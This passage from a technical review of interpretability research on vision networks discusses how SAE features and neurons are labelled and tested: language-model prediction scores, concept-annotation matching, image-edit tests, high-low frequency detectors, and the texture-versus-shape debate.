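For example, the language model labeled one feature as responding to green vegetation, especially the textures and veins of leaves and grass. Its predictions correlated with the actual activations at 0.76, but it predicted 9 for several squares where the activation was 5, and 0 for several where it was 1 or 2. Correlation can be high despite such errors, so a high score doesn't show that the label predicts the coefficients themselves. The label also failed to explain some of the evidence it was based on. A square whose caption described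 a blue and white sky had an activation of 6, higher than a square of lush grass.

To check whether the automatic score reflects human understanding, the researchers compared it with the results of their experiment on branches and water, in which people worked from pictures instead of captions. They excluded five participants whose descriptions were vague or missing. Most of the others correctly identified both concepts, but predicting the activations was harder.

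| Feature | Language model's score | Participants' average score |
|---|---|---|
| "Branches" | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| "Water" | 0.88 | 0.63 |

The language model did better than the average participant on both features, even though it saw only captions. The researchers also checked whether it scored well on the same pictures as people. They set aside six of the 20 test pictures because the feature wasn't active in them, which leaves the correlation undefined. For the other 14, the language model's scores and those of the 16 participants correlated at 0.62, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87.

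This result is encouraging but imprecise, because the interval includes both a very weak and a very strong relation. All the pictures also come from two features that people found fairly easy to name, so we can't tell from them whether the score ranks clear features above obscure ones. Testing that would require human predictions for many more features, which are slow to collect.

The researchers then calculated scores for 27 combinations of three image networks, three datasets and three types of SAE. One type, new to this comparison, uses matching pursuit, which picks the feature that best fits the activation vector, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder 100 times.

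| Type of SAE | Features active per patch | Variation captured | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | about 6,100 | 93 to 99 percent | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| Top-K | about 2,400 | 90 to 99 percent | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | about 100 | 89 to 99 percent | 0.28 to 0.43 |

Mean scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, although every SAE rebuilt the activations well. The researchers see this as further evidence that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee interpretable features. However, I doubt that the low scores apply to SAEs in general, given the numbers in the second column. The activation vectors have only 384 or 768 entries, so a sum of thousands of features is hardly sparse. By comparison, the dictionary for DINOv2 in *Into the Rabbit Hull* used about eight features per vector. The means also cover only the 200 most active of 12,288 features, which probably favours common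 backgrounds over a part such as a nose.

### What captions leave out

A low score can also result from inadequate captions. The captions do contain useful information, since the mean score for one SAE fell from 0.35 to about −0.01 when the researchers shuffled them at random. But they leave out some visual detail, as the researchers acknowledge. If a feature responds to fur that parts in a certain direction and the caption is only "brown fur", the language model can't predict the activations, however consistent the feature is. Many of the resulting labels used generic words.

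The grid also loses detail. Each of its 16 squares combines the activations of 16 DINOv2 patches, so a nose that fills one patch is averaged with 15 neighbours. The researchers suggest dividing pictures along object outlines instead, or using a multimodal model that takes the pictures directly as input.

Smaller language models sometimes did as well as larger ones. One with 4 billion parameters scored 0.33, the same as one with 26 billion, and the best score, 0.35, came from a model with 12 billion. This suggests that the captions limit the scores more than the language model's size does.

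### When measures of interpretability disagree

The choice of interpretability measure matters because different measures can rank the same SAEs differently. The researchers compared the prediction score with other common measures, including reconstruction, sparsity, the overlap between dictionary directions, and Pach and colleagues' monosemanticity score, which measures how similar a feature's exemplars are. Most pairs of measures were at most moderately correlated. Only three pairs correlated strongly, two of them in the opposite direction to what the researchers expected. For instance, sparser SAEs tended to have dictionaries with more nearly identical directions.

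In DINOv2's final layer, whether SAE features were better than neurons depended on the score used. SAE features had the higher prediction score, 0.35 against 0.28, but neurons had the higher monosemanticity score, 0.060 against 0.050.

The formula seems to cause at least part of this disagreement. The researchers use the monosemanticity formula as Pach and colleagues printed it, which pushes the scores of rarely active features towards zero. As expected, matching pursuit, by far the sparsest method, had the lowest monosemanticity score in all nine combinations of network and dataset, but it had the best prediction score in six of them. The scores do disagree as calculated, but this doesn't show that similar exemplars and predictable activations are unrelated.

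### Several features for one label

Another approach starts from labels that people have attached to photographs and looks for features that match them. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), Klotz, Dantas and colleagues used bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes, such as a striped belly or a cone-shaped bill, and everyday scenes labelled for 80 kinds of object. They trained SAEs on the class tokens of CLIP and DINOv2, so each feature describes a whole picture rather than one position in it.

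For each label, they compared the photographs that have it with the photographs on which a feature is active. They measured the match with the F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the feature's photographs have the label) and recall (how many of the label's photographs activate the feature):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Because of feature splitting, the best match for a label may be a group of features. Suppose 100 photographs show a striped belly. Feature A is active on 60 of them and on no other photographs, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 score is 0.75. Feature B is active on 50 photographs, including the 40 striped bellies that A misses, and its F1 score is 0.53. Together, A and B cover all 100 striped bellies and 10 other photographs, so their combined F1 score is 0.95.

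Klotz and colleagues start with one feature that matches a label well, set aside the photographs it covers, and look for the feature that best matches the rest. They stop when another feature no longer improves the score, or after three features in the main experiments. These groups consistently matched the labels better than single features did. When they allowed up to 20 features, five or fewer were enough for half of the bird attributes.

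A good match can still be a coincidence, especially in a large dictionary, which offers more candidates. Even the scores of untrained SAEs rose steadily with dictionary size. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

### Changing one thing in the picture

A feature can also match a label because it responds to something that usually appears with the labeled object. In one SAE, the four pictures that most activated the feature matched to "sports ball" were all about tennis, and one of them had no visible ball. Testing whether the feature responds to the ball or the tennis court requires two pictures that differ only in the ball.

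Klotz and colleagues made such pairs with an image generator. They changed one attribute of a bird, for example its breast pattern from solid to spotted, or removed one kind of object from a scene. After checking for failed edits, they had 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes.

If the labels are right, the features for a spotted breast should switch on after the edit, and those for a solid breast should switch off. The researchers' score is the average change for the added attribute minus the average change for the removed one. Suppose in 100 pairs the features for the added attribute switch on 40 times and off 5 times, an average change of 0.35, and those for the removed attribute switch on 10 times and off 30 times, an average change of −0.20. The score is then 0.35 − (−0.20) = 0.55. For the scenes, the score counts only the removal.

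The edits weren't perfect. When the researchers rechecked a sample of bird pairs that their automatic filter had accepted, they rejected about one in ten. Features matched to attributes that should have stayed the same also switched on or off in 21 percent of cases for birds and 12 percent for scenes. Klotz and colleagues call this drift low, but at the rate for birds, a single edited photograph is weak evidence.

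A basic check compared trained SAEs with an untrained one. A measure of interpretability should easily distinguish them, but several common measures could not.

- The matching score was clearly lower for the untrained SAE, and the response to edits fell almost to zero.
- The monosemanticity score hardly changed, although Klotz and colleagues averaged it over all features, which is not what it was designed for.
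- A measure called FMS, which trains a predictor to link features with attributes, failed to separate the two on birds but succeeded on scenes.
- CKNNA, which measures whether similar pictures still have similar representations after passing through the SAE, was higher for the untrained SAE.

The last result makes sense because an SAE can preserve the relations between pictures even if none of its features means anything to a person.

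The two measures that passed the check did not always agree. With CLIP and the bird photographs, top-K SAEs matched the labels better as their dictionaries grew from 128 to 2,048 features, but their response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. On the scenes, the response of most types of SAE also declined at the largest sizes, while their matching scores stayed level or improved. A large dictionary evidently contains more features that correlate with a label without depending on the thing it names. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes.

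I would not turn this into a general rule against large dictionaries. The decline was milder with DINOv2, and Matryoshka SAEs on DINOv2 responded best to the bird edits at the largest sizes. For two types of SAE, larger dictionaries reconstructed new bird photographs less accurately, which suggests there was too little training data for their size. Too little data can't be the whole explanation, because on the scenes reconstruction kept improving while the response to edits declined. The largest dictionary also had only 4,096 features, so the experiment doesn't show how one with 32,000 features and far more training data would perform.

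For comparison, the researchers trained a linear classifier for each attribute directly on the activations, using the human labels. Every SAE scored lower than these classifiers, so the network's activations contain more information about bills and bellies than the matched features capture. The absence of a "dog's nose" feature from a dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't represent noses.

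The features did not always match the labels. The features matched to "orange upperparts" were most active on four birds with orange plumage, but on three of them the orange was on the underside, so the features seem to represent the colour but not its place on the bird. For "purple underparts", which are rare in the dataset, none of the four most activating pictures was correct. In other cases the feature seemed right and the human annotation wrong. For example, one bird had a visibly striped breast but had not been given that label.

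No feature can match an attribute that the annotators left out. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some of the unmatched features represent simple patterns or backgrounds that still matter to the network.

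## Features that no short label fits

A feature can have a clear meaning even if it matches no label on a given list. For example, Network Dissection labelled a whisker detector "cat". Letting people choose their own words solves that problem, but a label such as "dog fur" can still be too coarse, fit only the strongest activations, or describe the wrong property of the picture. Some features also have no everyday name.

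### Several kinds of floppy ear

InceptionV1 has multiple channels that respond to floppy ears. They seem to differ in the ear's droop, length and surroundings, but anyone describing them briefly would give them all the same name. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses them to argue that describing a feature in words loses information even when the description is correct.

Giving similar channels the same short label can hide the differences between them. Suppose three channels respond to short, medium and long floppy ears. One dog gives them activations of 4, 1 and 0, and another dog gives them 0, 1 and 4. Someone who has labelled all three "floppy ear" will read both photographs as 5 units of floppy ear and miss the difference in ear length. The network may well depend on that difference, because it has so many breeds to tell apart.

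Some neurons in layer 3b respond to fur that parts in a particular direction, like the hair on a person's head, and the label "fur" leaves out the direction.

A longer label can restore some of the detail. "Long, drooping ear beside a cheek" is still easy to understand, but each added condition is another guess about what the channel responds to that somebody has to test. The article uses a picture to represent the feature instead. A picture keeps the droop of the ear, but it also includes details that may not matter to the channel, and the experiments with people suggest that viewers are not good at telling which details matter.

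### A feature without an everyday name

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also mentions things that people recognise at once but have no good word for, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. The article doesn't claim that a neuron detects this. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a case found in a real network, a group of fifteen neurons in layer 3a of InceptionV1 that nobody had expected to find.

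Spatial frequency measures how finely a picture varies from place to place. Sharply focused fur has a high spatial frequency, and a blurred lawn behind the dog has a low one. Each of the fifteen neurons responds when one side of its window has fine detail and the other side doesn't. They respond to the metal lattice of a microphone and the tiny head feathers of a hummingbird, both against blurred backgrounds. But they also respond to the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen, and to the text of a watermark, so "edge of an object" would be the wrong label.

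The researchers tested this reading with artificial patterns, fine on one side and coarse on the other, which they rotated step by step. Each neuron responded to a limited range of angles, and together the neurons covered the full circle. The weights also support this reading. The inputs from the previous layer fall into two groups, one for fine textures and one for coarse ones, and the same two groups feed every detector, differing only in how they are arranged.

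Simplified, a detector for fine detail on the left calculates

ReLU(H_left − H_right + L_right − L_left),

where H is the amount of fine texture on a side and L the amount of coarse texture. Suppose the left side of the window has 3 units of fine texture from the dog's fur and the right side has 2 units of coarse texture from the blurred lawn. The output is 3 + 2 = 5. In the middle of the dog, with 3 units of fine texture on both sides, it is 0. At the dog's other flank, where the lawn is on the left, the sum is −5 and the ReLU turns it into 0, but the mirror-image detector outputs 5.

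The next layer mostly uses these detectors to find where objects end. Of the 20 neurons in 3b with the strongest connections to them, eight help detect boundaries, and these eight often respond the same way whichever side has the fine detail. In the dog photograph, some of the activation along the dog's outline probably represents a sharp area next to a blurred one, which helps separate the dog from the lawn but is not a feature of either.

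Similar neurons exist in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet-50, all roughly 30 percent of the way through the network. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it would be extremely strong evidence for universal features if biologists found a feature in animals that was first predicted from an artificial network. Some neuroscientists had suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate.

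In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) have since reported something similar in mice. They recorded neurons in the first visual area of the cortex while the animals looked at 5,100 photographs. They then trained a network to predict each neuron's responses and used it to synthesise, for each neuron, 20 pictures that strongly activated that neuron but differed from one another as much as possible. When they showed such pictures to the same mice, the neurons responded on average 75 percent as strongly as they did to their single best picture.

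For many neurons, the pictures divided the receptive field into two parts, one that accepted any piece of a certain texture and one that needed a fixed pattern. In a random sample of 1,200 neurons, about 77 percent preferred finer detail in the texture part. Ding and colleagues write that this closely parallels the detectors in artificial networks. The match isn't exact, since InceptionV1's detectors seem to accept coarse patterns in general instead of one fixed pattern. The finding that the mouse neurons prefer object boundaries also comes from running the trained model, not from recordings.

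Still, this feature is hard to dismiss as something people merely read into pictures. It had no name because nobody had needed one, and it turned out to be fairly simple once researchers had coined a phrase for it. (Photographers do have a word, "bokeh", for the look of an out-of-focus area.) A new word wouldn't help much with the harder cases, which are neurons in 3b that seem to be on the way to detecting some animal body part but still respond to many other things.

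### Cat faces, car fronts and cat legs

Neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, a well-known polysemantic neuron, responds to cat faces, cat legs and car fronts. *Feature Visualization* generated several different pictures for it, which showed cats, foxes and cars.

Olah and colleagues reject the idea that the neuron detects a layout shared by faces and cars, with two eyes above a mouth or two headlights above a grille. The synthetic pictures show the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and the shiny fronts of cars. If only the layout mattered, there would be no reason for optimisation to add whiskers to one picture and shine to another, and the legs don't fit the layout at all.

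This argument is good but not conclusive. The extra term that makes the pictures differ can add unrelated details, and the pictures might share a texture or a curve that viewers overlook because they see a cat and a car. *Feature Visualization* notes in its appendix that when neurons in 4e respond to several concepts, these are "usually still visually similar". A more direct test would use drawings with the suspected common layout but no fur, whiskers or metal. A strong response would favour a shared property over separate meanings, and a weak one would do the reverse.

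A list such as "cat face, cat leg or car front" would describe the neuron well enough, but you couldn't tell from its activation alone which of the three was in the picture. Later layers can use other neurons to distinguish them, as they can with the car feature that InceptionV1 spreads over its dog detectors.

A neuron can respond to things that look different without being polysemantic. Olah and colleagues count the detector for dog heads facing either way as one feature, because both cases are dog heads, and reserve "polysemantic" for neurons that respond to unrelated things. The distinction is sensible, but deciding which things are related takes some judgment, and a neuron looks more unified when one word covers everything it responds to. Without the word "dog", a neuron that responded to both pugs and greyhounds might seem to have two meanings.

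### Labels that fit only the strongest activations

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) describes a neuron that responds to human faces and also to the faces of a cat and a lion. "Face" is therefore a better label for it than "human face", even though the nine images that activate it most strongly all show human faces. Another neuron in the study responds to flowers, although none of its top nine images contains any.

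Weak activations aren't always evidence of a second meaning. When one of InceptionV1's curve detectors activates moderately, the image usually contains a less perfect curve, so the label still fits.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives two examples from a language model of features whose meaning changes as the activation weakens. One feature's strongest activations are on text about nuclear weapons, but its weaker ones seem to concern international conflict more broadly. Another feature's strongest activations relate to the Space Shuttle. Its weaker ones include the word "shuttle" in a text unrelated to space, and "enterprise" as the name of an aircraft carrier instead of the spacecraft. The study describes it as common for the strongest activations to have a clear focus and the weaker ones to be noisier.

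Text may differ from images here, but the examples suggest why people found it so hard to predict how image neurons would respond to less extreme photographs. If a "dog fur" feature is at a third of its maximum, the photograph could contain some fur, blurry fur, or a woolly blanket.

### Texture or shape?

Suppose a neuron responds to every photograph of a dog in a dataset and to nothing else. It could be detecting dogs or the texture of their fur. Olah and colleagues note that people often have trouble saying which they mean, because they lack clear language for distinguishing an object detector from a texture detector that is highly correlated with the object. For example, neuron 143 in layer 4a first looked like a dog-head detector but is a fur detector.

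A well-known experiment seemed to show that convolutional networks mostly rely on texture. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as the outline of a bear with the surface of a clock, and recorded which of the two a network named. People favoured the shape. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), standard networks such as ResNet-50 classify by texture in 70 to 80 percent of cases. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge added support for the texture explanation in 2019, when they reported that a model can do surprisingly well on ImageNet even if it treats a picture as a collection of local features and ignores their arrangement.

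Later studies have found serious problems with the mixed pictures, known as cue-conflict images. Taken alone, the results from these pictures would imply that "dog" labels in such networks are often wrong and that "fur" is the safer guess.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues point out that the texture covers the background as well as the object. A convolutional network combines evidence from the whole picture, so this gives the texture an advantage unrelated to preference. The texture also includes some colour and bits of outline. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

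Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that many of the pictures are hard to recognise. When 88 people tried to identify the textures, their agreement was only 0.29, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The usual score also does not show how often a network recognises anything, because it is the number of correct shape answers divided by the number of correct answers of either kind. A network that gets 8 percent of the shapes and 2 percent of the textures scores 0.8, the same as one that gets 80 and 20 percent. This matters because convolutional networks choosing freely among all their labels named the shape only 4 percent of the time on average, and the texture 21 percent.

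Both teams proposed replacements. Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the tiles. A 3-by-3 grid breaks up the overall outline, while a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up the parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. The table shows the percentage of their original accuracy that 20 people and several networks kept.

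| | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 does worst by far when the shuffling breaks up small shapes. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, not texture, and that better training reduces this reliance. CLIP's results are closest to people's in every column.

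Their comparison between shape and texture is uneven. By their own measurements on a sample of photographs, smoothing left about half of the texture, whereas the 6-by-6 shuffle left only about 18 percent of the shape. A network could lose more accuracy from the shuffle just because the shuffle destroys more. Comparing networks and people within a column avoids this problem, and the basic ResNet-50 clearly differs from people in that comparison. The team also removed two kinds of information at once. Networks did best when only shape was left, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

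The result mildly supports the part-feature reading of the dog photograph. On a 224-pixel picture, the smaller tiles are about 37 pixels wide, so cutting the picture into tiles can split an eye or a nose. A network that stops recognising dogs when these tiles are shuffled probably depends on parts of about that size, as that reading predicts. But the tile edges also add lines that normal photographs don't contain, and these may cause some of the failure.

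Kim and colleagues instead made separate pictures for shape and texture. They used ten kinds of thing that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten recognised mainly by surface, such as strawberries. They scored a network by the rank it gave the right answer among all its labels, with 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. If the right answer came first, second and fourth in three pictures, the average would be (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3, or about 0.58. A network's texture preference is its texture score divided by the sum of its two scores.

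An ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 with the old pictures and 0.49 with the new ones. All the OpenCLIP and DINOv2 models that the team tested preferred shape. The change for ResNet-50 is large, but a value so close to one half depends partly on the choice of pictures, since the team selected classes that both people and networks could recognise. The pictures also combine the shapes of some objects with the surfaces of others. Results for hourglasses and strawberries don't show how much a network relies on a dog's fur compared with its head.

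Newer results make the old claim that convolutional networks rely almost entirely on texture look too strong, but they don't show that any particular label is correct. Whether a network relies mostly on shape or on texture, it can contain neurons for both fur and heads. To label a single feature, a researcher has to vary the fur and the outline separately and measure that feature's response.

### When the lawn counts towards the dog

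Background can mislead in the same way. If most photographs of a breed show the dog on grass, a feature that responds to lawns could raise the score for that breed, and someone looking at the feature's exemplars and attribution might think it responds to the dog.

A large background can add a lot to a score even if each piece of it adds little. In a 14 by 14 grid, a dog might cover 40 positions and the lawn might cover the other 156. If each position with fur added 1 to the network's score for "dog" and each position with grass added 0.2, the fur would contribute 40 and the grass about 31.

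Cue-conflict pictures have been used to measure the influence of the background. The 2025 study *Visual Anagrams* removed the texture from the background of these pictures and left it only inside the object's outline. This raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as a special training method meant to make networks rely more on shape. The networks themselves hadn't changed, so much of their apparent preference about objects was a response to the surroundings. The graffiti feature that contributes to "freight car" is an example from real photographs.

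For the dog on the lawn, the check requires two altered photographs, one with the dog on sand and one with the lawn but no dog. A dog feature should respond to the first but not the second, and a grass feature should do the opposite. A feature that needs both, like the neuron that responds to grass only near animals, should respond more weakly to both photographs, and "dog" and "grass" would each describe only part of what activates it.

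### Patterns that people can't see

Olah and colleagues mention a more radical objection from the sceptical literature, that networks rely on patterns people cannot perceive. If so, a neuron labelled "fur" might actually detect an imperceptible pattern that occurs alongside fur.

Without regularisation, feature visualization produces static, which gives some support to the idea that the network responds to patterns people can't see. Suppressing the static is reasonable if the goal is a useful picture, but the finished pictures then can't count as evidence against such patterns, because the method has already removed them.

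However, a neuron that can respond to static doesn't necessarily do so when it processes a photograph. *Feature Visualization* describes the patterns as ways of activating a neuron that don't occur in real life. The smoothing experiment also counts somewhat against the strongest version of the objection. The filter removed about half of the energy in the finest detail, yet even the basic ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its accuracy. But the other half remained, and an invisible pattern could also be a broad one that is too faint to notice.

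### Does the meaning belong to the network or the viewer?

After thousands of hours studying neurons, Olah and colleagues say they are convinced that the typical neuron, or in some cases the typical direction, is understandable, though not necessarily obvious. Many neurons puzzled them at first, and they give high-low frequency detectors as an example that turned out to have a simple explanation.

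Sceptics reply that people may misunderstand neurons that seem interpretable, or that these neurons may matter less to the network than uninterpretable ones. A person who looks at nine photographs of dogs will find some way to describe them, whether or not the description matches what the neuron detects. The doubts are strongest about the kinds of features most relevant to this report. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that almost everyone accepts edge detectors, while many researchers are sceptical about detectors for ears or faces.

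The optimistic claim is hard to refute as it stands, because a neuron that no one has explained may just need more study. The sceptical claim is also hard to refute if every successful label can be dismissed as a lucky guess. Either side could cite neuron 143, because its first label was a viewer's mistake and further study produced a better one.

A test in which people commit to labels before seeing the results would distinguish between the two views. One group would label a random sample of features, including some from late layers. A second group, given only the labels, would predict how the features respond to new pictures that activate them moderately as well as strongly, and to edited pictures in which fur, outline and background vary separately. Olah and colleagues also propose predicting what will change when someone edits a circuit's weights.

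The same people should also label random directions, without knowing which directions are random. If labels come mostly from the viewer, labels for random directions should give predictions nearly as accurate as labels for features. In that case, two people should also often give the same feature different labels that fit its exemplars equally well but fail on the edited pictures. If the labels describe the network, the predictions should be accurate for the features and wrong for most of the random directions.

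Part of this no longer needs human viewers. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) gives a blank white image to a model that handles both pictures and text, artificially switches on one feature in the part that processes images, and has the model describe the image. The method uses no exemplars, so a lawn or a sofa that happens to appear beside every dog can't directly influence the description. If the model describes fur, and people who saw only the exemplars also wrote "fur", the two labels support each other. But a description can't reveal a feature that words don't fit, and no photograph would switch on a single feature over a white background. Testing whether the same feature responds to fur on a real dog would still require the edited photographs.
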